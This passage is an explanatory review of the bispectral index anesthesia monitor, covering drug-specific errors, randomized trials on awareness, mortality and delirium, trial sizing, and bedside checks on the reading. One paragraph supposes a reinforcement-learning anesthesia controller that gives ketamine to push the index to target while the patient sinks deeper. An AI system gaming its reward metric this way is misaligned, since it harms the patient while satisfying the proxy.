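Dexmedetomidine poses the opposite problem, because the index falls even though a voice or a touch can easily rouse the patient. The sedative produces a state resembling non-REM sleep, and the EEG slows as it does in sleep. The index also stayed low in Moore's volunteers when they seem to have fallen asleep naturally.

*Different effects of propofol and dexmedetomidine sedation on electroencephalogram patterns* (Xi, Sun and colleagues, 2018) compared the BIS at matching levels of sedation in healthy men who received each drug on a separate day. Eight of the ten men completed both days. The other two never became deeply sedated on dexmedetomidine, and the researchers did not want to raise the dose.

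| Level of sedation | BIS with dexmedetomidine | BIS with propofol |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 89 | 87 |
| Responds only to a loud or repeated name | 66 | 74 |
| Does not respond to prodding or shaking | 44 | 54 |

At the same level of responsiveness, the index was 8 to 10 points lower with dexmedetomidine than with propofol, probably because light propofol sedation increases fast EEG activity while dexmedetomidine reduces it. *A comparison between dexmedetomidine and propofol for sedation* found a similar gap in intensive care patients, with a median BIS of 46 in the ten on dexmedetomidine and 53 in the ten on propofol. Both groups had a median Ramsay sedation score of 5, which describes a patient who reacts sluggishly to a tap on the forehead or a loud noise. With so few patients, the gap could easily be due to chance.

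Other patients have had much higher readings on dexmedetomidine. In one group, the BIS averaged 76 when patients responded only to their name spoken loudly or repeatedly, and 68 when they no longer responded to prodding. A controller therefore can't correct for the drug by subtracting 10 points, because even the typical value at a given level of sedation varies between studies.

*Dexmedetomidine reduces propofol and remifentanil requirements during bispectral index-guided closed-loop anesthesia* (2014) used the same kind of dual-loop controller as the trial that found a 6% reduction in propofol with nitrous oxide. The 28 patients on dexmedetomidine needed 29% less propofol during maintenance than the 28 on placebo. Some of this reduction is surely real, because patients also need less propofol to lose consciousness after dexmedetomidine. But if the index falls further than the patient's state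 justifies, the controller will withdraw too much propofol, exaggerating both the reduction and dexmedetomidine's apparent advantage over nitrous oxide.

In the hypothetical patient, a reading 8 points too low makes the controller cut propofol by 0.8 µg/ml, or 18% of the usual 4.5. Xi's gap comes from giving each drug alone, and nobody knows whether it holds when the two are combined, so this figure is only a guide to the size of the possible error. The trial's summary results don't suggest that patients were harmed. Still, an underdose could let a patient wake during surgery, while an overdose usually slows recovery.

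Even among the drugs used in the original calibration, the same level of sedation can produce different BIS values. *Utility of BIS for sedation management during monitored anaesthesia care* (Parida, 2010), a letter to a journal, recounts a comparison of sevoflurane, propofol and midazolam. The BIS often fell below 60 with sevoflurane and propofol but never went below 65 with midazolam, although several patients given midazolam had stopped responding. A controller giving midazolam to reach a BIS of 50 would have kept increasing the dose in patients who were already unresponsive.

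### Choosing a drug for its effect on the number

The anesthetists in these studies added ketamine for pain and dexmedetomidine for sedation, which unintentionally changed what a given index value indicated about the patient. A paralyzing drug has the same effect when it removes the muscle activity of a patient who is close to waking.

The hidden-monitor trial shows how much this can improve a score. The control patients had a median index of 39 during surgery and spent 34% of the time between 40 and 60, while patients on the full dose of ketamine spent 95% of the time in that range. By the measure used in controller trials, the ketamine patients had by far the better anesthetic. Yet the anesthetists, who could not see the index, judged the anesthesia adequate in both groups. Some of the improvement may have come from a lower dose of propofol, but the extra fast activity from ketamine would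 have raised the score even if the propofol dose had been the same.

Now suppose that somebody chose the drugs for their effect on the index. The invented patient is too deep, with 6.0 µg/ml of propofol and an index of 35. Reducing the propofol to 4.5 µg/ml would bring the index to 50. Leaving the propofol alone and giving enough ketamine to raise the index by 15 points would also bring it to 50, but the patient would then have the equivalent of 7.0 µg/ml of propofol and be deeper than before.

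Moore's reward is minus the distance from the target, so it is −15 before treatment and zero after either remedy. A reinforcement learning agent that could give ketamine would therefore have no reason to prefer the first remedy, and would choose the second if it moved the index sooner. It could do this without any concept of a monitor or of deception. The BIS-rewarded agents described earlier cannot make this choice because they control only propofol, or propofol and remifentanil. An anesthetist graded on time with the index between 40 and 60 would have the same two options, and would know which one helped the patient.

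## Trials of steering anesthesia by the index

An index that is often wrong about individual patients could still be worth using if anesthetists do worse without it. To find out, researchers have randomly assigned patients to anesthesia guided by the index or by something else. Some trials counted how many patients remembered their surgery, which is the best-known harm of too little anesthetic. Others counted deaths and cases of delirium, which earlier studies had linked to too much anesthetic.

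### Five trials of awareness with recall

The B-Aware trial, published as *Bispectral index monitoring to prevent awareness during anaesthesia* (2004), enrolled 2,463 adults at high risk of awareness, for example because of heart surgery, major trauma or an earlier episode. Nearly all received a paralyzing drug. Anesthetists kept the BIS between 40 and 60 in one group and worked as usual, with the monitor off, in the other. Blinded interviewers questioned the patients up to three times over 30 days, and a blinded committee judged each report. The committee confirmed awareness in two patients in the BIS group and 11 in the routine group, a reduction of 82% (confidence interval 17% to 98%).

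That result is fragile, because one more case in the BIS group would have raised the P value from 0.022 to about 0.06. Adding the reports that the committee considered possible but did not confirm brings the totals to 22 and 27, which is no clear difference. But many of the unconfirmed reports were dreams, so including them probably hides part of any real effect.

In one of the two BIS-group cases, the index read 79 to 82 while the patient felt a metal instrument in the mouth. The high reading was correct, but it did not prevent the awareness. In the other case, the patient heard the saw that opened the breastbone while the index read 55 to 59.

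The next trials compared the index with the concentration of anesthetic vapor in the patient's breath. A gas analyzer can measure this at the end of each breath out, and after a while it closely follows the concentration in the brain. *Anesthesia awareness and the bispectral index* (2008) reports the B-Unaware trial, which randomly assigned 2,000 high-risk patients to a BIS target of 40 to 60 or an exhaled gas target of 0.7 to 1.3 MAC, with an alarm to prompt the anesthetist when the gas fell too low. Two patients in each group were definitely aware, and the groups received almost the same amount of gas.

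*Prevention of intraoperative awareness in a high-risk surgical population* (Avidan, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2011) repeated the comparison with about three times as many patients. In this trial, BAG-RECALL, seven patients in the BIS group and two in the gas group had definite awareness. If the two methods worked equally well, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 18% of the time.

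The Michigan Awareness Control Study enrolled surgical patients in general, rather than only high-risk patients. In the trial, reported in *Prevention of intraoperative awareness with explicit recall in an unselected surgical population* (Mashour, Shanks and colleagues, 2012), a computer sent alerts based on either the BIS or the anesthetic concentration. The investigators stopped the trial early because it was unlikely to find a difference. By then, awareness had occurred in 8 of 9,460 patients in the BIS group and 11 of 9,376 in the concentration group. Compared with concentration alerts, BIS alerts could have had any effect from reducing awareness by about 70% to increasing it by about 80% and still be compatible with those counts.

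The fifth trial, *Bispectral index monitoring prevent awareness during total intravenous anesthesia* (2011), took place in China, where earlier work had put awareness under intravenous anesthesia at 1%. All 5,228 patients had a BIS monitor, but the control group's screens were covered. Four patients in the BIS group and 15 in the control group were aware during anesthesia (P = 0.002).

The groups in the Chinese trial had 2,919 and 2,309 patients. Assigning each patient by a fair coin toss would almost never produce a gap that large. Either the investigators planned unequal groups or they lost more patients from one of them, and unequal losses could bias the result.

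| Trial | Patients | Index compared with | Aware, index group | Aware, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Aware | High risk | Routine care | 2 of 1,225 | 11 of 1,238 |
| Chinese trial | Intravenous anesthesia | Routine care | 4 of 2,919 | 15 of 2,309 |
| B-Unaware | High risk | Gas alarm | 2 of 967 | 2 of 974 |
| BAG-RECALL | High risk | Gas alarm | 7 of 2,861 | 2 of 2,852 |
| Michigan | Unselected | Gas alert | 8 of 9,460 | 11 of 9,376 |

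### Routine care and gas alarms

Fewer patients were aware during anesthesia with the index than with routine care in both trials that compared the two. The three trials that compared the index with gas alarms found a total of 17 cases of awareness with the index and 15 with the alarms.

Alex Evers, one of the B-Unaware investigators, thought B-Aware had used too weak a comparison. In WashU's *Monitoring device fails to lower risk of anesthesia awareness*, Evers compares its control group to one "that got no treatment". Scott Kelley, the medical director of the monitor's manufacturer, replied in Citeline's *Anesthesia awareness* that anesthetists do not routinely work with gas targets and alarms, and that a protocol that guarantees plenty of vapor should be expected to prevent awareness. Both have a point, since B-Aware is relevant to a hospital that would otherwise change nothing, and B-Unaware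 to one that could switch on an alarm instead of using the monitor.

A gas alarm doesn't measure brain activity, so it is a little surprising that it does as well as a brain monitor. The likely reason is that many remembered episodes involve a large or lengthy underdose, which either device can detect. Investigators in the Chinese trial recovered index recordings for six of the 19 aware patients, and in five of them the BIS had been above 60 for 19 to 106 minutes. An index can detect an episode like that even if it is inaccurate around 55. This would also explain how the BIS could reduce remembered awareness while missing about half of the hand squeezes in Russell's studies.

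The BIS monitor and the gas alarm fail in different circumstances. Muscle activity and ketamine can shift the index without changing the exhaled gas concentration. A concentration of 0.7 MAC may be too low for an unusually resistant patient, but the gas alarm will not sound. Of the four aware patients in B-Unaware, three had gas concentrations below 0.7 MAC and only one had a BIS above 60. Four patients are too few to rank the devices, especially since many patients who were not aware must also have had concentrations below 0.7 MAC at some point.

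Cochrane's *Bispectral index (BIS) for improving intraoperative awareness and early postoperative recovery*, a 2019 review of 52 studies, pooled the two comparisons separately:

| Index compared with | Participants | Odds ratio for awareness (95% CI) | Awareness per 1,000, index and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical signs | 9,765 | 0.36 (0.21 to 0.60) | 3 and 9 |
| Exhaled gas | 26,572 | 1.13 (0.56 to 2.26) | 1 and 1 |

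An odds ratio below 1 favors the index. The reviewers rated the certainty of both estimates as low. Only five of the 27 studies in the first row had any cases of awareness. The anesthetists in every trial necessarily knew they were using an extra monitor, and this alone may have made them pay closer attention. Compared with guidance by clinical signs, guidance by the index also led patients to open their eyes 1.8 minutes sooner and leave the recovery room 6.9 minutes sooner.

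### Intravenous anesthesia

With propofol, the anesthetist has no exhaled concentration to monitor. The pump displays a simulated concentration, which still looks adequate if the line comes loose. This happened to the one patient with recall in the Colombian controller study. The index should therefore add more with propofol than with inhaled anesthetics, because it is the only continuous measurement of whether the drug is affecting the brain.

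*Efficacy of bispectral index monitoring for prevention of intraoperative awareness* (2013), a meta-analysis of the same five trials, seems to confirm this. With intravenous anesthesia, the rate of awareness was 0.15% with the index and 0.73% without it. With inhaled anesthesia, the rates were 0.13% and 0.11%.

But the meta-analysis reaches those intravenous totals by counting every B-Aware patient as intravenous, when only about 43% of them were. This puts the two trials that compared the index with routine care in the intravenous group and the three that compared it with gas alarms in the vapor group. Because the comparison differs along with the drug, the pooled figures cannot show that the index helps *more* with propofol than with a vapor. The Chinese trial on its own does support using the index with propofol.

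Some evidence indicates that BIS guidance also helps patients who breathe an anesthetic vapor, compared with routine care. In a secondary analysis, Mashour and colleagues found 4.7 times fewer cases of definite or possible awareness in the BIS group than in patients who had received no alerts of either kind. But they did this analysis after seeing the main result, and the patients without alerts had not been randomly assigned to that group, so the finding is suggestive at best.

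Anesthetists giving propofol cannot use a gas alarm instead of the index, so the practical case for the index there does not depend on that comparison. In 2012 the British agency NICE recommended processed-EEG monitors as an option for every patient having intravenous anesthesia. When a patient on propofol is also paralyzed, the anesthetist has neither movement nor a measured drug concentration to go by. The index matters most in these patients, but it also has a known weakness in them, because it may rise too little if they start to wake.

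### The British national audit

The fifth National Audit Project (NAP5) collected reports of awareness from hospitals across Britain and Ireland, whereas trials mostly study patients who agree to take part. In *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*, Pandit and Nimmo analyze 141 reports that the audit judged certain, probable or possible, against roughly 2.67 million general anesthetics. This rate of about one per 19,000 is far below the one or two per thousand found by interviewing patients.

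Much of the gap comes from how patients are asked. *Assessment of intraoperative awareness with explicit recall* (Mashour, Kent and colleagues, 2013) compared two methods in the same 18,847 patients. A structured interview about a month after surgery found awareness in 0.1%, while the hospital's routine quality checks the day after surgery found it in 0.02%. A 2026 review, *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia*, describes a trial of hospital policies on benzodiazepine sedatives in which none of the 19,768 patients spontaneously reported awareness. At a rate of 0.1%, interviews would have found about 20 cases.

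The audit's great strength is that it can compare techniques. In 118 of the cases the technique was clear enough to classify:

| Technique | Anesthetics | Awareness reports | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor, no paralysis | 1,357,600 | 7 | 1 in 194,000 |
| Vapor with paralysis | 1,095,100 | 90 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Intravenous, no paralysis | 95,200 | 3 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Intravenous with paralysis | 108,400 | 18 | 1 in 6,000 |

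Anesthetists used a paralyzing drug in 45% of anesthetics, and those patients accounted for 92% of the reports. Intravenous anesthesia with paralysis had the highest rate of reports, but several of the intravenous cases happened outside the operating room or without a target-controlled pump, so the anesthetic itself may not be the cause.

Differences in who reports awareness may also explain part of the apparent effect of paralysis. *Awareness During Anaesthesia* (Sandhu and Dash, 2009) cites a study of 11,785 patients in which the rate of awareness was 0.18% with a paralyzing drug and 0.10% without. That difference is less than twofold, compared with about thirteenfold among the audit's classified cases. The smaller study had few cases, so its ratio is uncertain. Still, people who woke up unable to move are probably more likely to contact the hospital than people who woke, stirred and were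 put back to sleep.

### Awareness despite a monitor

Six of the audit's 141 patients (4.3%) had a BIS monitor, while anesthetists used some kind of processed-EEG monitor in 2.8% of all anesthetics. Anesthetists choose monitors for patients they are worried about, so this difference does not mean that monitors cause awareness. Among paralyzed patients on intravenous drugs, 23% had a monitor, but only two of the 18 who were aware did. Pandit and Nimmo take that as a hint, worth testing, that monitors protect against awareness. If monitoring had no effect, two or fewer of the 18 would still have had a monitor about one time in six.

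The individual cases are more informative than the ratios. Nine months after an abdominal operation, one elderly patient mentioned overhearing the surgeons discuss where to cut, and quoted them exactly. The chart showed a BIS in the 40s throughout and a normal vapor dose of 0.9 MAC. Another patient heard people talking while the surgeons closed the abdomen, and felt some pain. That patient's chart showed a BIS below 55 and vapor as low as 0.4 MAC.

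In a third case, steering by the index may have contributed to the patient waking. An elderly patient needed urgent surgery for bleeding after a heart operation, and the anesthetist used the BIS to choose the dose, holding the vapor at about 0.4 to 0.6 MAC. Every charted BIS value was below 60. The patient woke while the staff were positioning them for surgery, heard the discussion and could not communicate. A gas alarm set at 0.7 MAC would have sounded, but the anesthetist might well have silenced it because the low dose was deliberate.

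These readings are weaker evidence against the index than they seem. The anesthetists charted the BIS only at intervals, so a brief rise could have gone unrecorded. The display also lags. In one experiment that Pandit and Nimmo describe, researchers switched a monitor's input between recordings from awake and anesthetized patients, and the number took 25 seconds on average to adjust. In at least one of the six cases, the patient probably became aware after the operation had ended but before the paralyzing drug had worn off. Sandhu and Dash mention a separate case in which a heart patient felt the chest being opened at a recorded BIS of 47.

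The audit also exposes a limit of the gas alarm. In 106 of 136 cases, or 78%, an alarm would probably not have prevented the awareness:

- In 43, it came during or just after the initial injection, before the vapor had taken over.
- In 22, the patient was on intravenous anesthesia.
- In 21, the anesthetist had already turned off the vapor at the end.
- In 16, someone gave the paralyzing drug by mistake before the anesthetic.
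- In the other four, the concentration was above 0.7 MAC or the anesthetist had chosen to go lower.

By contrast, all the definite cases in B-Unaware and BAG-RECALL happened during surgery itself. The tie between the index and the gas alarm is therefore weak evidence of how they compare at the start and end of an anesthetic, when most of the audit's cases occurred. An index could in principle help at those times if the anesthetist attaches the electrodes before the first injection and leaves them on until the paralysis has worn off.

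### Deaths after light and deep anesthesia

Automated controllers improve on manual control mostly by reducing the time with the index below 40. Whether this benefits patients depends on whether deep anesthesia harms them.

*Anaesthetic depth and complications after major surgery* (Short, Campbell and colleagues, 2019) cites a meta-analysis of observational studies that found 21% higher mortality with deep anesthesia. Short's group tested whether the depth of anesthesia was responsible in the BALANCED trial, which enrolled 6,644 seriously ill patients aged 60 and over who were having major surgery. The anesthetists aimed for a BIS of 50 in half of the patients and 35 in the other half. Both targets were well within ordinary practice.

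A year later, 6.5% of the light group and 7.2% of the deep group had died. The hazard ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.73 to 1.07), so the trial did not show that light anesthesia reduces mortality, but a reduction of up to about a quarter is still possible. The investigators had expected about 10% of patients to die, and the lower death rate gave the trial less statistical power than they had planned.

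The groups' median BIS readings also ended up closer together than planned, at 47 in the light group and 39 in the deep group, a gap of about 8 points instead of 15. Anesthetists reported difficulty hitting the target in half of all cases. The deep group received 42% more vapor (0.88 MAC against 0.62) for this small difference in BIS, as one would expect on the flat part of the index's response to dose. The trial therefore compared two quite different doses even though the readings were similar.

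Only one patient, in the light group, had confirmed awareness. That is reassuring, since 39% of all patients averaged less than 0.7 MAC, the level at which a gas alarm would sound. But the result does not rule out responses that patients later forgot, and these patients were older people, who need less anesthetic.

### Delirium

Delirium is sudden, fluctuating confusion and inattention that can follow surgery, particularly in older people. It often means a longer hospital stay and sometimes a lasting loss of independence.

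Evered (2025), in *EEG‐guided anesthetic titration and perioperative cognitive disorders*, reports on a planned substudy of BALANCED in which researchers followed 515 patients for five days. Delirium occurred in 19% of patients after light anesthesia and 28% after deep anesthesia, an odds ratio of 0.58 (confidence interval 0.38 to 0.88). If the effect is real, using light rather than deep anesthesia prevents delirium in about one patient in eleven.

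The ENGAGES trial (2019) compared EEG guidance with usual care in over 1,200 older patients. *Burst Suppression During General Anesthesia and Postoperative Outcomes* (Pawar and Barreto Chang, 2022) reports that guided patients spent a median of 7 minutes in EEG suppression, compared with 13 under usual care, and 32 minutes with a BIS below 40, compared with 60. Yet 26% of the guided patients and 23% of the others became delirious, a difference that chance could easily explain. ENGAGES-Canada (2024) repeated the test in 1,140 patients having heart surgery. Guidance cut the time in suppression from about 12 minutes to 4, but 18% of patients in both groups became delirious.

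An earlier trial, CODA (2013), had found less cognitive decline with BIS guidance. Pawar and Barreto Chang point out that CODA changed the dose much more than ENGAGES did, and the other two trials fit the same pattern:

| Trial | Vapor, lighter group | Vapor, deeper group | Result, lighter and deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODA | 0.57 MAC | 0.93 MAC | Less cognitive decline |
| BALANCED | 0.62 MAC | 0.88 MAC | Delirium 19% and 28% |
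| ENGAGES | 0.69 MAC | 0.80 MAC | Delirium 26% and 23% |
| ENGAGES-Canada | 0.66 MAC | 0.80 MAC | Delirium 18% and 18% |

Perhaps only a large cut in dose prevents delirium. But with only four trials, other differences between them could produce the same pattern, and the BALANCED doses come from the whole trial rather than the substudy. None of these trials shows that the index was necessary. Nobody seems to have checked whether giving older patients less vapor without the index would have the same benefit.

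Recent reviews have not settled whether EEG guidance reduces postoperative delirium. Da, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electroencephalogram-guided anesthesia on postoperative delirium in older adults after surgery*, call the findings so far inconsistent. An earlier meta-analysis of five studies had favored EEG guidance, but *Molecular and Clinical Considerations for Anesthesia in the Aging Brain* (2025) suggests that publication bias may have exaggerated the benefit. Berger-Estilita and colleagues point to a possible benefit among the older patients in ENGAGES, though researchers looked for it only after the trial had not shown one overall. Gu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness assessment of Bispectral Index monitoring compared with conventional monitoring*, looked at cognitive problems more broadly and found a 15% lower risk with the BIS, though the confidence interval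 (0.73 to 0.99) only just excludes no effect.

### A low index as a sign of frailty

Observational studies linked low readings to bad outcomes strongly enough to motivate these trials, but the trials found much less. One reason is that a frail brain can produce both the low reading and the bad outcome. *Postoperative Delirium Across the Perioperative Pathway*, a 2026 review, warns against treating burst suppression as a direct cause of delirium in every patient, because older or cognitively impaired people may show it at fairly low doses of anesthetic.

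This can be misleading. Suppose, for example, that 20% of patients are frail, and that half of the frail patients become delirious, compared with 15% of the others. Suppose also that burst suppression doesn't affect anyone's risk of delirium, but that at the same dose it occurs in 60% of the frail patients and 20% of the others.

| | Frail | Not frail | Delirious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 patients with suppression | 120 | 160 | 84 (30%) |
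| 720 patients without suppression | 80 | 640 | 136 (19%) |

In observational data, delirium would be over one and a half times as common after suppression. But a trial that abolished suppression would leave delirium at 22% in both groups, because it would not make the frail patients any less frail.

One large study cited by Pandit and Nimmo found that a low BIS together with low blood pressure at a low dose of vapor was associated with higher mortality. Sensitivity to the drug can explain that more easily than overdose can. Pawar and Barreto Chang add that aging thins the cortex and lowers EEG voltage, and that commercial algorithms don't adjust for age, so a monitor may overestimate suppression in an old person. They also describe two mortality studies by the B-Unaware group. The first, in heart surgery, found a 29% higher risk of death for each hour with a BIS below 45. The second, in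 a larger group of patients, found no association.

Frailty cannot explain the BALANCED substudy's result, because random assignment should have spread frail patients evenly between the two groups. On the best reading of the evidence, deep anesthesia probably causes some delirium, but much less than the observational studies suggest. A low index at an ordinary dose is still a useful sign that the patient may need extra care after surgery, but raising the index to 50 will not make the patient less frail.

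### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose that researchers want to know whether a monitor halves remembered awareness, from 2 per 1,000 to 1 per 1,000. With the usual 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This gives

n = 7.85 × (0.001996 + 0.000999) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

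or 47,000 patients in all. The five awareness trials together had about 34,000. Even in a trial of 47,000, the answer would rest on roughly 47 cases in one group and 24 in the other.

Now suppose that the researchers want to show that a controller keeps the index on target for 15 percentage points more of the operation, about the average gain in the controller trials. If patients vary with a standard deviation of 20 points (an assumed but reasonable figure), each group needs

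n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 15² ≈ 28

patients. The trial of the readout is therefore over 800 times smaller than the trial of the outcome, and a single hospital could finish it in a few months.

B-Aware needed only about 1,200 patients per group because it enrolled people with a risk of awareness near 1% and assumed that the monitor would prevent nine cases in ten. A trial designed to detect a halving of the risk would have needed about 4,700 per group. Enrolling high-risk patients also lowers the estimated cost of preventing a case. At $16 per use, and with 138 patients monitored for each case prevented, B-Aware estimated that cost at about $2,200. If the monitor prevented one case per thousand in ordinary patients, preventing a case would cost $16,000.

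Other researchers measure something easier than awareness. Kumar, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Bispectral index-guided versus standard anaesthesia monitoring for intraoperative awareness prevention*, calculated that a trial of awareness would need 45,000 patients per group. The formula above gives about 7,100 for their assumptions, but either number was far more than they could enroll, so they based the sample size on sevoflurane use and enrolled 200 patients. Patients in the BIS group received about a quarter less sevoflurane and woke a few minutes sooner, and 19% of them had low blood pressure, compared with 36% of the standard monitoring group.

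Nobody in either group was aware. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the BIS did not reduce awareness compared with careful clinical monitoring, but with no cases among 100 patients, the true rate in either group could be as high as 3.6%. Despite its title, the trial therefore provides almost no evidence about awareness, though it is good evidence about sevoflurane.

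## How anesthetists notice that the index is wrong

An anesthetist who doubts the index needs evidence that doesn't fail for the same reasons as the index, so a second brain monitor is usually a poor check. In Schüler's replayed recordings, ketamine raised the readings of all three makes of monitor.

Suppose the index misses one waking patient in ten, and another check misses one in five. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both miss about one waking patient in fifty. But if everything that makes the index miss a waking patient also makes the check miss that patient, the two together still miss one in ten, the same as the index alone.

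When an index reading is unclear, Lersch and colleagues advise quickly ruling out and treating the most serious causes, such as pain from the surgery, waking or unstable circulation. After a sudden high reading, the anesthetist should therefore glance at the patient and the drug line before working through the other checks, which start on the monitor's screen.

### Checks on the screen

A low signal quality score suggests a bad recording. WFSA notes that misplaced or loose electrodes, pacemakers and electric scalpels can falsely raise the index. A high EMG bar beside a high index suggests that muscle activity is raising the index. But muscle activity also returns when an unparalyzed patient wakes, so a high EMG isn't a reason to dismiss the index. Good signal quality and a low EMG show only that the recording is clean.

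Anesthetists can check the index against the raw EEG waveform. Under propofol or an anesthetic vapor, the small, fast waves of an awake person usually give way to large, slow ones, with smaller waves of about ten per second riding on them. Berger-Estilita and colleagues (2026) liken relying on the index alone to using an ECG only to count the pulse. Reading the waveform avoids most of the index's delay and the errors that come from its formula, such as those caused by switching between equations. It does not avoid errors in the signal itself, because the same electrodes pick up the same muscle activity and drug effects.

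The spectrogram, also called a density spectral array, plots time along the bottom and frequency up the side, and shows power as color. A steady rhythm appears as a horizontal band, so slow changes are easier to see than in the EEG waveform. According to *Applications and Limitations of Neuro-Monitoring in Paediatric Anaesthesia and Intravenous Anaesthesia*, a trained anesthetist can easily identify the patterns that go with particular drugs and depths of anesthesia.

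| Drug | Typical pattern | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Propofol | Bands below 4 Hz and at 8–12 Hz (alpha) | The alpha band can be faint in older patients |
| Sevoflurane and similar vapors | The same two bands, with the gap between them filling in at higher doses | Looks much like propofol at lower doses |
| Ketamine | Added fast activity around 25–35 Hz, often with a weaker alpha band | Looks like muscle activity or waking |
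| Dexmedetomidine | Slow waves with brief bursts around 12–15 Hz, as in non-REM sleep | Looks like anesthesia in a patient whom a voice can rouse |

The last column matters as much as the middle one. Kreuzer notes that forehead muscle activity seems to peak between 25 and 30 Hz, which is within ketamine's range. Strong surgical stimulation can shrink or abolish the alpha band, which may be a sign of arousal, but ketamine can also weaken it without waking the patient. Some patients have answered commands while their EEG showed two clear bands, so the bands don't guarantee unconsciousness.

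A suppression ratio well above zero suggests very deep anesthesia, whatever the index reads. The ratio depends on the height of the waves rather than their frequency, so it can show that fast activity has pushed the index up. Berger-Estilita and colleagues write that commercial monitors commonly underestimate suppression, but can overestimate it when an old person has low-voltage EEG. The anesthetist can check whether the EEG is really suppressed by looking for flat stretches in the waveform.

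### Checks away from the screen

Next, the anesthetist checks that the drug is reaching the patient. The gas analyzer is enough to check a vapor, but with propofol the anesthetist has to look at the syringe, the tubing and the place where the tubing enters the vein.

Anesthetists then check the patient's anesthetic chart for the times of recent events, since ketamine, a paralyzing drug or the first incision can each move the index within minutes.

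To find out how paralyzed the patient is, the anesthetist applies four small electric shocks to a nerve, usually at the wrist, and counts the twitches. This *train-of-four count* runs from four, with little or no paralysis, to zero, with deep paralysis. The lower the count, the less a still patient or a low EMG bar indicates unconsciousness, and at zero neither is evidence of it.

Clinical signs come last because they are the least specific. Besides pulse, blood pressure, sweating and tears, Lersch and colleagues recommend checking pupil size and brainstem reflexes. Each sign is weak evidence, but all are useful because they don't depend on the forehead electrodes. Opioids constrict the pupils, however, so small pupils are little evidence that a patient on remifentanil is adequately anesthetized.

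### Two cases

In the first of two invented cases, an unparalyzed patient on a steady dose of propofol has an index of 45, which rises to 70 within five minutes of a ketamine injection. In the second, a deeply paralyzed patient also has an index of 45, but the propofol line has disconnected under the surgical drapes.

| Check | Index 70 after ketamine | Index 45 with a loose line |
|---|---|---|
| Signal quality | Good | Good, helped by the paralysis |
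| EMG | Low | Low, awake or not |
| Waveform | Smaller, faster waves | Slow waves fade as propofol wears off |
| Spectrogram | New fast band, weaker alpha | Both propofol bands fade over minutes |
| Suppression ratio | Zero | Zero |
| Dose | Unchanged, line intact | Normal on the pump's screen, line apart |
| Recent events | Ketamine, no new stimulus | Nothing unusual |
| Twitches | Four | None |
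| Clinical signs | Pulse and pressure may rise | Pulse and pressure may rise |

In the ketamine case, the chart shows the likely cause of the high index, a recent ketamine injection. The timing fits, because the index in Linassi's patients rose above 60 about four minutes after the injection. The best evidence about the patient's state is that they can move but lie still and do not squeeze a hand when asked. Since propofol is still flowing as before, the anesthetist has good reason to leave the dose unchanged.

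After a dose of ketamine, the EEG waveform and the pulse would both mislead the anesthetist. Ketamine produces the same fast EEG activity that raises the index. It also stimulates the circulation, so a racing heart may seem to confirm the high index when the drug has caused both.

If this patient were paralyzed, none of the checks would settle the question. The safest course would probably be to keep the propofol at the dose that had been adequate before the injection, unless surgery had just become more painful.

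In the second case, the anesthetist can settle whether the drug is reaching the vein by following the line by hand from the syringe. The pump's screen would mislead, because it counts all the drug that leaves the syringe, including any that leaks out. The pump's pressure alarm detects a blocked line much better than an open one. Paralysis makes the signal quality and EMG bars look reassuring, and it can also keep the index low.

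Just after the propofol line disconnects, a reading of 45 may be correct because the brain still contains the drug. No check based on the EEG can reveal the fault until the drug starts to wear off, but looking at the tubing can. Several minutes later the patient may be close to waking, and if the index still reads 45, it is wrong, though that would be an extreme case. Judging by Schuller's awake volunteers, the index would rise by about 20 points in most patients. A rise that large warrants a search for the cause, even if the new value looks only a little high.

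If the index stays low, the EEG waveform is the best check on the screen. Paralysis does not produce the large slow waves of anesthesia, so a trained reader should notice that they are missing. If anything, a controller with a set point of 50 would make matters worse by slowing a pump whose drug is not reaching the patient.

### Whether anesthetists can learn to read the EEG

These checks require anesthetists to read the EEG waveform, which many have never learned to do. *Advancing electroencephalography education in anesthesiology* (Berger-Estilita, Saxena and Gisselbaek, 2025) reviews the few studies of whether teaching them helps.

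Barnard and colleagues (2007) gave anesthetists in New Zealand a 15-minute slide lecture, then asked them to rank EEG recordings. Most could tell awake recordings from anesthetized ones, about as well as the BIS and Entropy monitors did. Bombardieri and colleagues (2020) taught a 35-minute session on four patterns: wakefulness, anesthesia without slow waves, anesthesia with slow waves, and burst suppression. Clinicians with no earlier EEG training scored significantly better on a test afterwards than before, though some of their gain may have come from taking a test a second time. Those with earlier training did not improve, probably because they already knew the material.

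Fahy and colleagues (2019) tested a longer course, in which trainee anesthesiologists spent an hour a week with neurophysiologists, reading real recordings and getting feedback. The trainees later scored higher on the EEG questions of a national exam than both the national average and colleagues who had not taken the course, although many took the exam a year after the course ended. A fourth project, DREAMER, combined online lessons about the spectrogram with supervised practice during operations.

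These results show that the basic patterns can be learned, but they are little evidence of whether anesthetists can catch a false index. The tests as described used recordings in which the EEG matched the patient's state in the usual way. Barnard's anesthetists did as well as the monitors on that task, but they may have made the same mistakes on the same recordings, which would make them useless as a check. A better test would mix recordings from awake, paralyzed volunteers, which Schuller's team already has, with recordings from anesthetized patients and ask trained anesthetists to tell them apart.

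Some evidence comes from real operations. The *Protocol for the electroencephalography guidance of anesthesia to alleviate geriatric syndromes (ENGAGES-Canada)* describes teaching the waveform as crucial to that trial. Guidance reduced the time patients spent in suppression, so trained clinicians following a protocol changed the anesthetic they gave. But burst suppression is the easiest pattern to recognize, and recognizing it helps prevent too much anesthetic, not too little.

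The evidence of failure is also indirect. In the British audit, patients were aware while their anesthetists charted reassuring numbers, but nobody knows what the waveform would have shown. According to Berger-Estilita and colleagues' review, even neurology trainees, who spend three to six months reading EEGs under supervision, often say they lack confidence and skill. But their task is harder than an anesthetist's because they have to diagnose disease.

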